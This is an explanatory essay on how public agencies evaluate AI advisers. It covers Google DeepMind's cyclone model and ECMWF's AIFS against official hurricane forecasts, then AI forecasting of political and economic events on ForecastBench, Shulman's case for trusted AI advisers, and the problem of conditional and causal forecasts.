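Weather forecasters had been combining imperfect sources of advice for decades before AI models arrived. A physics-based weather model takes measurements of the present atmosphere and solves equations to predict what will happen next, which requires a supercomputer. An AI weather model starts from the same kind of measurements, but it has learned from decades of records how one state of the atmosphere tends to follow another, and it runs in minutes. In 2025 the US National Hurricane Center, which issues forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific, began consulting an experimental AI model from Google DeepMind. The same year, the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which serves 35 countries, put its own AI model into full service.

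### How forecasters score a hurricane forecast

Every six hours while a storm is active, the Hurricane Center forecasts the position of the storm's centre and its maximum wind speed at eight times, from 12 to 120 hours ahead. After the season, its staff use all the observations to reconstruct what each storm did. Track error is the distance between the forecast position and the reconstructed one. Intensity error is the absolute difference between the forecast wind speed and the reconstructed one.

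Some seasons are harder to forecast than others, so the Center also calculates skill, which compares the error with that of a simple baseline. For track, the baseline is a statistical model named CLIPER5. It works from the storm's current motion and the habits of past storms, and it knows nothing about the surrounding atmosphere. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season*, define skill as

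skill (%) = 100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error

For Atlantic storms in 2025, the average error 48 hours ahead was 191.0 nautical miles (354 km) for the baseline and 49.2 nautical miles (91 km) for the official forecast. The official forecast therefore had a skill of 74%, meaning that its error was 74% smaller than the baseline's. A forecast with negative skill is worse than the baseline. A similar statistical model provides the baseline for intensity.

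The Center compares models only on forecasts that all of them made, so that skipping difficult storms doesn't improve a model's score. It also scores the model output that forecasters had at the time. The main US global model takes about four hours to run, but the official forecast goes out after three, so forecasters use the model's previous run, shifted to match the storm's latest position. The Center scores this shifted version.

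Forecasters also blend models, most simply by averaging their forecasts. A more elaborate blend, which the National Hurricane Center calls HCCA, weights each model by its past performance and corrects its known biases. An AI model that is no better than the others can still improve the blend if its errors differ from theirs.

### What forecasters knew in June 2025

Google DeepMind released its cyclone model on 12 June 2025, early in the hurricane season. The company trained it on a reconstruction of the world's past weather and on records of nearly 5,000 cyclones from 45 years. According to Google DeepMind's *How we're supporting better tropical cyclone prediction with AI* (2025), the model's five-day track forecasts for storms in 2023 and 2024 were on average 140 km closer to the storm's actual position than those of ECMWF's physics-based system. Its intensity errors were also smaller than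 those of HAFS, the US government's specialised hurricane model.

The Hurricane Center had an independent evaluation of Google's model. Kate Musgrave's team at Colorado State University found its skill equal to or greater than that of the best models in use, though Musgrave still wanted to confirm the result on live storms. Google also published more than two years of past predictions for others to check. It labelled the model experimental and told the public to rely on official agencies for warnings.

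Tests on past storms can overstate a model's skill, because its developers may keep adjusting it until it does well on them. A referee who later reviewed the model for the journal *Nature* wrote, in the published *Peer Review File*, that live forecasts are much harder than standard tests. The referee had independently evaluated the model's live forecasts and found that they gave better probabilities for a storm's strength than existing models did.

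Forecasters saw the AI's live predictions beside the physics-based models and the observations, and wrote the official forecast themselves. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, Hogsett explains that the Center and its partners tested AI tools before using any for operational decisions. Forecasters then began using the tools in their forecasts during the season, as they gained experience. Asked whether AI would replace forecasters, he answered with a "resounding 'no'".

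They could see how the model was doing before the season ended. In August, James Franklin, a retired branch chief at the Center, shared error figures for Hurricane Erin. *New AI forecast model shines during Hurricane Erin* (2025), from the Florida television station Local 10, reported that the AI had the best track and intensity forecasts for the first three days. Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reported that by early November the AI led on both measures for the season so far in both oceans.

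### How the AI did in 2025 and 2026

The official figures for the Atlantic largely confirm those early tallies. The first table gives average track errors in nautical miles.

| Atlantic track error, 2025 | 12 h | 24 h | 48 h | 72 h | 96 h | 120 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 20.4 | 31.1 | 49.2 | 81.4 | 113.9 | 168.5 |
| Google DeepMind (AI) | 19.6 | 26.4 | 41.4 | 66.5 | 111.7 | 173.1 |
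| ECMWF physics-based model | 22.4 | 37.8 | 65.2 | 102.7 | 126.2 | 174.5 |
| US global model (GFS) | 26.8 | 46.0 | 78.9 | 128.6 | 221.3 | 362.3 |
| US hurricane model (HAFS-A) | 27.4 | 45.1 | 71.9 | 107.1 | 145.3 | 180.2 |
| Weighted blend (HCCA) | 20.5 | 31.3 | 52.5 | 87.4 | 118.4 | 162.4 |
| Simple baseline | 41.0 | 88.8 | 191.0 | 293.5 | 377.2 | 428.8 |
| Number of forecasts | 193 | 170 | 135 | 103 | 78 | 59 |

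From one to three days ahead, the AI model's average error was 15 to 18% smaller than the official forecast's, although Cangialosi and colleagues call its advantage slight. Hogsett states that the official forecast surpasses any individual model. It did surpass the physics-based models over the three seasons to 2025, but for Atlantic tracks in 2025 it surpassed this AI model only at five days.

The second table gives average intensity errors in knots (a knot is 1.85 km/h).

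| Atlantic intensity error, 2025 | 12 h | 24 h | 48 h | 72 h | 96 h | 120 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | 6.1 | 9.3 | 13.1 | 14.6 | 17.2 | 20.4 |
| Google DeepMind (AI) | 7.1 | 9.4 | 12.3 | 14.6 | 17.3 | 21.9 |
| US hurricane model (HAFS-A) | 7.2 | 10.7 | 15.5 | 16.2 | 20.6 | 21.8 |
| US global model (GFS) | 8.2 | 12.8 | 20.2 | 25.8 | 30.5 | 32.2 |
| ECMWF physics-based model | 9.2 | 14.8 | 24.3 | 29.6 | 32.2 | 35.3 |
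| Simple baseline | 8.4 | 13.7 | 22.9 | 31.0 | 35.0 | 37.3 |
| Number of forecasts | 195 | 174 | 137 | 104 | 78 | 59 |

Here the AI and the forecasters were about equal. ECMWF's model, the best individual physics-based model at forecasting a hurricane's track, did worse here than the simple baseline at 48 hours. A model that gives good advice on one question may therefore give poor advice on a closely related one.

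In the eastern Pacific, the AI was further ahead of the official forecast on track but clearly behind it on intensity. Their average track errors were within half a nautical mile of each other at 12 and 24 hours, but the AI's was smaller at 48 hours (38.7 nautical miles against 41.1), 96 hours (56.7 against 77.8) and 120 hours (87.3 against 111.9). ECMWF's physics-based model had an average track error of 136.1 nautical miles at 120 hours. The official forecast had a smaller intensity error than the AI at every lead time, from 5.4 knots against 6.3 at 12 hours to 14.2 against 16.7 at 120 hours. These averages come from 180 forecasts at 12 hours and 49 at 120 hours.

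There is less evidence than the number of forecasts suggests, because forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm tend to be wrong in the same direction. The Atlantic season had only 13 storms, and the comparison leaves out the first two because the AI model was not yet available. The gap between the AI and official five-day forecasts in the Atlantic could easily be due to chance. The advantage at two and three days is more convincing because it appears in both oceans.

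Only preliminary results exist for 2026. Franklin's figures up to 6 September show that the AI predicted storm tracks more accurately than all other publicly available models across the Atlantic, eastern Pacific and central Pacific, and more accurately than the official forecast, according to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026). The Center published its last two annual reports in April 2025 and March 2026, so official figures for 2026 will probably follow in spring 2027.

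### What the AI added to the official forecast

The forecasters in these comparisons had already seen the AI's advice, so the published figures do not show what the forecasters would have predicted without it.

The official track forecasts did improve. In the eastern Pacific, they set records for accuracy at every lead time from 24 to 120 hours, with errors 15 to 30% below the average of the previous five years. But the storms were also somewhat easier to forecast, since the simple baseline's errors fell too. Skill, which adjusts for this by comparing forecast errors with the baseline's, rose from 68.5% to 75.6% at 72 hours. In the Atlantic, skill at 48 hours rose only from 71.1% to 72.0%. The forecasters were also improving before the new models came. *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025) found that official Atlantic track forecasts set records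 at every lead time in 2024. The AI may well have contributed in 2025, but these figures cannot separate its contribution from better physics-based models, more experience and luck.

Google and the Center both cite Hurricane Melissa as an example of the AI's value. Melissa struck Jamaica on 28 October 2025 as a Category 5 hurricane, the highest category. Steering winds were weak and the models disagreed widely, yet slides from NOAA, the Center's parent agency, show that four days before landfall the Center forecast a major hurricane over western Jamaica with a track error of only 11 nautical miles. The AI's track forecasts were about as good as the official ones or slightly better, and far better than those of the other individual models. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) credits the model with enabling the Center's advance warning. Hogsett agrees that the AI models identified the likely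 track and intensity very early, but he cautions against judging a tool by one storm and mentions others that the traditional models forecast better.

Forecasters could measure the benefit by recording a provisional forecast before looking at the AI's and then scoring both. This would also show whether they give the AI too little weight. In 2025, copying the AI's forecast would have improved their Atlantic track forecasts at most lead times. They could not have known that in June, and giving a new AI limited weight was a reasonable precaution that made their forecasts only a few nautical miles less accurate. The precaution would be harder to defend after a second season with the same result.

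Consistency is another reason, besides accuracy, to keep forecasters in charge. It is hard to plan an evacuation around an official forecast that swings back and forth every six hours, and from 2023 to 2025 the official track forecasts changed less from one cycle to the next than those of the leading physics-based models. It may be better to give the AI more weight in a blend of models than to put it in charge. Google's *Nature* paper, *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, whose authors include Hurricane Center staff, found that adding Google's model to a weighted blend improved the blend substantially.

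The Center is also publicly accountable for its forecasts, whichever model its forecasters followed. Under a 1993 law on government performance, it has annual targets for track and intensity errors in its 48-hour Atlantic forecasts. In 2025 it missed both, with a track error of 53.4 nautical miles against a target of 52 and an intensity error of 13.7 knots against a target of 10. The Center published these figures in its report and attributed the intensity miss mainly to the unusually large share of forecasts that involved rapidly strengthening storms.

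### Parallel running at the European Centre

ECMWF took longer to adopt AI, and did more of its testing in public. It began by running models from companies, including Google DeepMind, Huawei and Nvidia, every day from its own data on the current weather. It put the results on its public charts for comparison with its own forecasts. It then built its own model, the Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS), and from October 2023 ran it four times a day alongside its physics-based model. AIFS became operational 16 months later, on 25 February 2025, which meant that it had round-the-clock technical support and that anyone could use its forecasts (ECMWF, 2025). ECMWF kept the physics-based model running, and national weather services choose between the two.

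*Forecast performance 2025* (Haiden and Chevallier) reports that the AI's errors several days ahead were typically 5 to 15% smaller than those of the physics-based system. The AI also made fewer large errors, such as badly wrong temperatures on still winter days.

The pre-operational version of AIFS sometimes forecast negative rainfall, produced too much drizzle, and predicted more rain from convective showers than rain in total. Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues fixed this by building limits into the model so that rainfall cannot fall below zero and showers are always a fraction of the total (*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS*, 2025). To check that the limits caused the improvement, they trained the same model without the limits, and its rain forecasts were about as poor as the old version's.

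But 16 months of parallel running didn't reveal every flaw. The Centre put a new version into operation in February 2025 and had to replace it six months later to correct a problem with its rain forecasts. A long record for one version of an AI adviser is weaker evidence about the next version, so an agency has to repeat at least part of the trial with each update.

An AI adviser can also get worse when its input data changes, even if the AI itself doesn't. AIFS starts its forecasts from the physics-based system's estimate of the current weather. When ECMWF prepared to upgrade that system in 2026, it found that its AI ensemble, which produces many alternative forecasts at once, performed worse when started from the new system's data. It retrained the AI on the new data, gave users test forecasts, and upgraded both systems on the same day in May. Without that check, the upgrade would have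 made the AI's forecasts worse. Because AIFS depends on the physics-based system, ECMWF also can't simply retire that system to save money.

The Centre also told users about the remaining faults. When the AI ensemble became operational in July 2025, Lang and Magnusson's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* listed odd pressure values near mountains, false cold spells in forecasts more than a week ahead for places such as the Red Sea region, and traces of rain in deserts. Forecasters can allow for such errors once they know about them.

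### Where the AI forecasts were weaker

Many AI weather models underestimate how strong a cyclone will be, which is their most serious weakness. In 2025, ECMWF's AI model forecast hurricane tracks better than both its physics-based model and the Hurricane Center's official forecast, but had practically no skill at forecasting intensity, according to Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026).

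Developers trained AIFS to minimise its squared error at each point on the map, which taught it to blur its forecasts as the future becomes less certain. If it predicts a violent storm 100 km from where the storm actually occurs, the forecast is wrong both where it predicted the storm and where the storm was. A weaker, more spread-out storm somewhere in between gets a better score.

ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies in tropical cyclone forecasts* shows that training the model on its own multi-step forecasts improved its tracks but made it badly underestimate intensity. Leaving that step out preserved most of the gain in track and greatly reduced the bias. Allen, Bruinsma and colleagues (2026), in *AIFS-TC*, instead corrected the forecasts afterwards. Their simple correction made AIFS's intensity forecasts competitive with the best in use from 12 hours to seven days ahead, even for rapidly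 strengthening storms.

Google's model largely avoids the problem, although its grid is similarly coarse, with points about 28 km apart. This is probably partly because its training data includes records of past cyclones and their wind speeds. Google says that scientists do not yet fully understand how the model forecasts intensity so well at this resolution. This matters to forecasters because it is hard to tell when a method will fail without fully understanding why it works.

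Heavy rain is another weakness. AIFS is better than the physics-based model at forecasting moderate rain (1 to 10 mm a day), but it predicts too few days with more than 10 mm. During a storm in the southern Alps in April 2025, gauges recorded as much as 446 mm in 24 hours. ECMWF's physics-based and AI ensembles both gave early signs of an extreme event, but both underestimated it, the AI ensemble by a larger margin.

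### Unprecedented extremes

An AI model can be better on average and still fail in the rare storm that matters most. AI models learn from past weather, so they may forecast poorly when a storm is unlike any on record. Physics-based models use physical laws that still apply to such a storm, but they can also fail because they approximate processes too small for their grids. In *Can AI models reliably forecast extreme weather events?*, Nath and Palmer (2026) call for more rigorous testing before public forecasting agencies adopt AI widely.

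Several events from 2025 count against the objection. In January, heavy snow fell on the US Gulf Coast, which ECMWF staff estimate happens about once in 100 years. The event has no clear parallel in AIFS's training data. *Operational release of AIFS Single 1.0* (Pinnington, Prieto Nemesio and Moldovan) reports that AIFS forecast the snow accurately four days ahead. AIFS also gave signs of it ten days ahead, earlier than the physics-based model. Both models predicted extreme rainfall totals two days before more than a metre fell in a week on parts of Queensland, Australia. For an April heatwave in France, the AI ensemble's forecasts were closer to the real temperatures than the physics-based ensemble's from about a week ahead.

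These cases show that an AI model can forecast events that are very rare in its training data. They are not evidence of how often it will do so, because ECMWF's own staff selected them and a list of successful forecasts leaves out any false alarms.

In a broader test, *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI systems with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on tropical cyclones. Some of the researchers work for the insurer AXA. The best AI system, from Google DeepMind, gave better probability forecasts of location than the ensemble for 90% of the storms evaluated in 2025, so its advantage did not come from a few easy storms. The researchers conclude that AI models can capture physical relationships that hold well beyond typical weather, but they also found continuing limitations in intensity forecasts and in the range of outcomes the models allow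 for.

Hurricane intensity was hard to forecast in the 2025 Atlantic season. Three hurricanes reached Category 5, the second-highest number on record, and the simple baseline's errors were up to 90% larger than usual. Google's model still did about as well as the forecasters. However, Category 5 hurricanes are rare but not unprecedented, and the model's training data includes earlier ones.

Running more scenarios may help with rare events. An outcome with a 1% chance will be missing from a set of 50 independent scenarios about 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61), while a set of 1,000 will contain about ten examples of it. Google's model produced 50 scenarios for each storm in 2025 and 1,000 in 2026. But more scenarios help only if their range is right. *WeatherNext 3* (2026) reports that Google's newer model is slightly more accurate on cyclones than its predecessor, but that the newer model's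 scenarios tend to be too similar to one another. A forecaster who relied on them would underestimate the chance of the worst cases.

The standard scoring method can also hide failures. The *Nature* referee pointed out that counting only the cases in which every model predicts a storm favours a cautious model that misses many storms but forecasts the rest well. The referee also questioned how far results from the Atlantic, where data is good, carry over to the Indian Ocean, and noted that the paper claimed forecasts up to 15 days ahead but gave little evidence beyond five days.

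The objection is therefore weaker for storm tracks than for record-breaking winds and rain. A stricter test would be to remove the strongest storms from the training data, check whether the model can still forecast them, and count false alarms as well as misses. Until AI models pass such tests, it is sensible for both agencies to keep running their physics-based models and have forecasters look closely when those models disagree with the AI, as they already do.

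### Why these advisers were easy to judge

A five-day hurricane forecast can be checked five days later, whereas the probation reform in Gilbert's example took two years to produce its first results. The Hurricane Center issued 538 official forecasts for the two oceans in 2025, so even a single season gave a useful, if imperfect, comparison. It also had old baselines, such as the simple track model, whose first version dates from 1972, long before anyone could have chosen it to make an AI look good. Because both agencies publish their errors, outsiders such as Franklin and the Colorado State team could examine the AI without waiting for its developer to admit a fault.

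The record still covers only the forecasts, not whether mayors ordered better evacuations or whether more people left in time. A town gains little from a more accurate forecast if it cannot act on it.

Forecasters also have the advantage of learning what happened after every forecast, including those where they overruled the AI, because a storm follows the same path whatever they predict. An official who refuses a claim or keeps a defendant in jail often never learns what would have happened otherwise.

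## Forecasts of political and economic events

Anyone can look up the outcomes of elections, wars and interest rate decisions later, so researchers can score AI predictions of them. By late 2026, the best AI systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters. That accuracy counts in their favour as policy advisers, but an official choosing between options needs to know what each would lead to, and a forecasting record mostly covers what happened under the option that somebody chose.

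### Scoring a forecast

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about the cold war, and began collecting expert predictions that he could check later. Harford (2026) recounts in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that the specialists were barely more accurate than chance. Tetlock later identified a small group of people who did much better, and called them superforecasters.

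The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast probabilities and what happened. For a single yes-or-no question it is

(*f* − *o*)²

where *f* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose two analysts in a finance ministry answer the same five questions in January.

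| Question | Outcome | Analyst A | A's score | Analyst B | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will the central bank cut rates by June? | Yes | 95% | 0.0025 | 75% | 0.0625 |
| Will the government lose a confidence vote? | No | 5% | 0.0025 | 25% | 0.0625 |
| Will inflation end the year above 3%? | Yes | 95% | 0.0025 | 70% | 0.0900 |
| Will two neighbouring countries sign a ceasefire? | No | 5% | 0.0025 | 30% | 0.0900 |
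| Will a large bank fail? | Yes | 5% | 0.9025 | 40% | 0.3600 |
| Average | | | 0.1825 | | 0.1330 |

Analyst A was closer to the truth on four out of five questions but has the worse score, because squaring the gap between forecast and outcome adds a large penalty for a confident mistake. A ministry would probably agree with that ranking, since relying on A's forecast would have left it unprepared for the bank failure.

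The score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but reports *f*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *f*)² + (1 − *p*)*f*² = (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The first term on the right is smallest when *f* equals *p*, so forecasters do best by reporting what they really believe. The second term reflects how uncertain the event is, and honest reporting doesn't reduce it. Someone who correctly gives an event a 70% chance still expects to score 0.21, so a Brier score means little unless one knows how hard the questions were. The Brier score also gives every question equal weight, whether it concerns a bank failure or a chess player's rating.

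### Testing on past events and on live questions

The quickest way to test an AI forecaster is to ask it about events that have already happened, but it may have already seen the answers. A language model learns from text up to a certain date, so testers ask only about later events. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) points out that these dates are often estimates and that developers may add newer material in later stages of training. A system that searches the web may also find an article updated after the event. A model can also learn answers indirectly, as the researcher Carl Shulman described in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours. History happened only once, so a model that has learned about the recession of 2008 has also learned something about unemployment and health in the years around it.

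The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Someone who writes questions today about 2023 is more likely to ask about a bank that failed than about the hundreds that didn't, so a question about a bank is itself a clue that it failed. And developers can tune a system to past questions, as they can to past storms.

*AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, describes the most careful claim of this kind. On two past rounds of questions, a system called AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.108 (lower is better), against 0.111 for the superforecasters' median. Its developers found leaked information in 1.65% of its search results. They also ran a live test, but its 64 questions were too few to tell whether the system was better or worse than market prices.

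ForecastBench, a benchmark that the Forecasting Research Institute launched in 2024, uses only questions whose answers are not yet known. Market questions, such as whether fighting between India and Pakistan will cause at least 100 military casualties by a given date, come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, including Polymarket, Metaculus and one run by RAND. Dataset questions, such as whether protests in Niger will increase by at least 10% over a month, come from fixed templates applied to public statistics. In the original design, AI teams had 24 hours to answer 1,000 questions, which made it impractical for people to answer on the AI's behalf.

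For comparison, Karger and colleagues recruited 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters to answer a random 200 of the questions. Each member of the public had an hour for 20 questions. The superforecasters had nine days, and for roughly the second half they could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The benchmark uses each group's median forecast.

Live questions prevent leaks, but they may not matter to a government. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), the technical report on the system described above, criticises the live benchmarks for including chess ratings and podcast rankings. Live benchmarks are also slow. ForecastBench ranks a new system only after 50 days, and some of its questions are about events ten years away.

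### AI systems against superforecasters

In ForecastBench's first round, in July 2024, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.096 and the public 0.121. The best language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 0.122 when it was given the current market forecasts for market questions. The best model without those forecasts scored 0.136.

By October 2025, the best model had overtaken the public but not the superforecasters. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger gave GPT-4.5 a score of 0.101 and the superforecasters 0.081, where lower is better, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions. They expected the best model to match the superforecasters in November 2026. They found that GPT-4.5 had mostly copied the market forecasts it was shown. Its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those forecasts and were identical to them in 26 of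 122 cases.

AI systems drew level with superforecasters a little earlier than expected. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. In Cassi's system, several models search for recent information and forecast separately, then pass their reasoning to another model, which gives the final answer. In October, Harford gave the best AI system's score on the benchmark's index as 68.8 and the superforecasters' as 68.9. A forecaster would score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to everything that then happened and a 31.1% chance to everything that didn't. Perfect foresight would score 100 and answering 50% every time would score 50, so both the best AI system and the superforecasters scored closer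 to guessing than to perfect foresight.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores date from 2024, when the superforecasters answered different questions, and that they worked largely alone with little chance to update their answers. The first objection is serious, and the institute itself warns that its adjustment for question difficulty becomes less reliable over time. It planned a new human round for autumn 2026. The second objection is partly wrong, since the superforecasters did have a group stage, though they couldn't revise their forecasts over the following months as they would for a client. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also quotes a superforecaster who objects that, with so many AI systems entering, one would eventually beat the human score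 by luck.

Copying matters more for governments. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that by 11 August, 442 of the forecasters on ForecastBench had done worse than the market price available to them, and none had demonstrably done better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test on US interest rate decisions, in which an AI system matched but did not beat the market. According to its own explanation of one forecast, the system had relied heavily on market trackers. For an official who already follows the market, such an adviser has an overlap close to 1 and adds almost nothing. It could be more useful on the many policy questions that have no market, but a record built from market prices is least informative about those questions.

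FutureEval, a tournament run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, avoids the problem of old human scores by recruiting professional forecasters every season. Metaculus hides their answers from the AI systems until the questions close. The questions concern events a few months away at most, such as how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter. Metaculus compares a team of ten professionals with a team of the ten best AI systems, and a score of 0 means that the teams did equally well. The AI team scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports −0.26 for the summer, a difference that could easily be chance. Four of the ten professionals still individually beat every AI system. A team of all 274 AI systems scored −12.08, so an agency would do better to combine a few strong AI systems than to use every one it can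 find.

AI systems have also done well in open competition. *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, September 2026) reported that an AI had won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. De Neufville cautions in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that such contests are more like exhibition matches than strict comparisons. He works with an AI forecasting company and had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

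Forecasters of both kinds do worse on AI itself, a subject of growing interest to governments. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that they have underestimated its progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics that year, and it has since solved one. A good average record may therefore be a poor guide when a field is changing unusually fast.

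Even so, few officials have superforecasters to consult. Hiring a team of them costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Alexander, while an AI system can answer almost any question immediately. For a ministry that now relies on unrecorded guesses, AI forecasts are probably already an improvement. The ministry could check this by scoring its staff's forecasts alongside the AI's.

### Shulman's argument for advisers that nobody can responsibly ignore

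In his 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman considered what would happen if AI advisers became far better than people and everyone could verify it. A minister who makes a bad decision today can usually say that the experts disagreed. If the public knew that a reliable system had given a clear best estimate, a minister who acted against it and failed would lose that excuse, while one who followed it and failed would have some protection from blame. Shulman compared this to journalism, where even partisan outlets often mislead by selecting true facts but seldom invent a source, because others can easily check. AI could make many more kinds of failure as easy to check as an invented source.

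The public would need a reason to trust the system. Shulman suggests that left-wing and right-wing computer scientists could each train a model purely to predict accurately, then inspect its internal workings to find what it represents as true. If models from opposing camps kept giving the same answers, people without technical knowledge could reasonably believe those answers, as they believe scientists of different religions who agree about the dinosaurs. But models from different developers tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than this comparison suggests.

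Shulman uses COVID-19 to show how AI advisers could help at each stage of a crisis. He puts the damage at more than $10 trillion and calculates that spending up to $100 billion a year to prevent such a pandemic would have been worthwhile. When the first patients appeared in Wuhan, local officials had reasons to play down the outbreak. An adviser could have warned China's leaders how an uncontrolled outbreak would hurt them, and local officials could have raised the alarm on its recommendation with less risk of blame. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention blocked other laboratories' tests while faults delayed its own. An adviser could have told the president how much harm the delay would do and which objections to overrule.

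Shulman argues that governments spent too little on vaccines, and spent it too late, because officials feared the embarrassment of paying for one that failed. An AI adviser would have recommended spending perhaps ten times as much. It would also have recommended challenge trials, which deliberately expose vaccinated volunteers to the virus, and identified the committees likely to delay the trials.

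This example has the same weakness as any test on past events, since Shulman knows that the vaccines worked. An adviser in early 2020 could only have given a probability. An official who ignores a well-founded 70% forecast will still be right three times in ten, so one decision would rarely prove anyone irresponsible, though a long series might.

Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objected that some social questions may be unanswerable however intelligent the adviser is, at least without experiments that it cannot run. Shulman replied that some people already predict political and economic events better than others, which shows that skill is possible, and that people understand disease and the economy much better than they did 200 years ago. He argued that AI would add vastly more effort to the same work. Tetlock's research supports the claim that some people are better forecasters, but that doesn't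 show how much forecasting skill can improve, and Shulman mostly didn't answer the point about experiments.

Wiblin also doubted that people would trust an AI merely because it had an excellent record, since they already believe many falsehoods. Shulman answered that not everybody has to trust it. National leaders could use systems that their own allies had built or audited, and leaders want policies that work or are at least popular. If even 5% of voters took reliable assessments seriously and switched sides because of them, politicians would have a strong reason to follow good advice. This argument is plausible for leaders who want to know the truth. Shulman worries about those who don't, and expects AI to make public understanding either much better or much worse, though he thinks better is more likely.

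The last objection was that politics is a contest for power. An opposition party might ask its own adviser how to delay a vaccine until after the election. Shulman conceded that parties sometimes cause failures that the public blames on the government, but said that the tactic depends on the public being confused about who is responsible. Voters with good advisers could tell a natural disaster from a poor response to one, and sabotage would lose the party votes. For this to work, the voters' advisers would have to know what would have happened under a different policy, and no forecasting tournament has shown that an AI can work that out.

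### From a forecast to a decision

A finance minister deciding whether to raise taxes needs one forecast of inflation if taxes rise and another if they don't. These are conditional forecasts. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems in about late 2025 and found them significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones, such as whether inflation will exceed 3%. Experts he spoke to in November 2026 thought the systems had improved but were still behind the best superforecasters.

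ForecastBench's first round, which also asked models about pairs of events, gave an early sign of the difficulty. A conditional probability is the chance that both events happen divided by the chance that the condition does, so estimating it requires understanding how the two are connected. GPT-4o, the best model on these questions, scored 0.130, where lower is better. Multiplying the superforecasters' separate forecasts, as if the events were unrelated, gave 0.076.

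Conditional forecasts are also hard to score, because a government tries only one option. If it raises taxes, nobody will learn what inflation would have been without the rise, so half of the adviser's forecast can't be scored. An adviser could exaggerate the dangers of every option it opposed without hurting its record, provided the government always took its advice. Court data has the same gap, because it doesn't show what jailed defendants would have done if released.

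Even two accurate conditional forecasts can recommend the wrong option. Suppose that an outbreak is equally likely to be severe or mild, and that travel restrictions reduce the chance of many deaths in either case:

| Chance of many deaths | Severe outbreak | Mild outbreak |
|---|---|---|
| With restrictions | 60% | 10% |
| Without restrictions | 80% | 20% |

Suppose also that the government imposes restrictions in 90% of severe outbreaks and 10% of mild ones. When there are restrictions, the outbreak is therefore severe nine times out of ten, and the chance of many deaths is 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10% = 55%. Without restrictions, the chance is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 20% = 26%. An AI that gave these two forecasts would do very well in a tournament, but a minister who compared them would conclude that restrictions roughly double the chance of many deaths. The minister needs to know the chance of many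 deaths if the government imposed restrictions regardless of severity (35%) or never imposed them (50%).

These last two figures are causal forecasts. An adviser could produce them by forecasting separately for severe and mild outbreaks, as in the table, and then weighting the two equally. Ten such factors would give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, far too many for a human team but manageable for an AI. Alexander knows of a company that does something like this, but he knows of no study of how well it works. The method can also go wrong if the adviser leaves out a factor that matters.

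*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests causal forecasts in Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations compete. A model reads a report on the game at turn 60 and predicts later events. The researchers can then copy the saved game, change one thing, such as a civilisation's form of government, and play out both versions. On ordinary questions about the game, nine models had average Brier scores between 0.220 and 0.313, so some did worse than if they had always answered 50%. A companion analysis found that models also underestimated the risk of disasters. In about half of the most distant forecasts, a civilisation's treasury fell below a level that the model had given it only a 10% chance of falling below. These were not the best models of late 2026, and Freeciv is much simpler than a real country, so the study is more useful as a way to test causal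 forecasts than as a measure of how well today's advisers make them.

A good adviser must also think of options that nobody has proposed, which a tournament with fixed questions can't test. And officials who receive a finished forecast may miss out on thinking the subject through, which Harford compares to having a language model write an essay. He also cites research by Tetlock and colleagues which found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. Officials who make their own forecast before reading the AI's would keep some of that benefit.

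### What "objectively better" advice can mean

People who agree on every forecast can still disagree about what to do. Suppose that closing schools for a month during an epidemic would prevent 300 deaths, but two million pupils would each lose a month of schooling. That is about 6,700 pupil-months of schooling lost for every death prevented. Someone should favour closing the schools only if they think a life is worth more than that. A better forecast would change the figure, but people would still have to decide how much lost schooling a life is worth.

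Shulman imagines an AI adviser telling a president how to get a vaccine out before an election, which would help the president win and, in this case, also benefit public health. When those two goals conflict, advice that is excellent for the president may be bad for the public. An agency buying an AI adviser therefore has to specify whose goals the advice should serve, and an elected official should answer for that choice.

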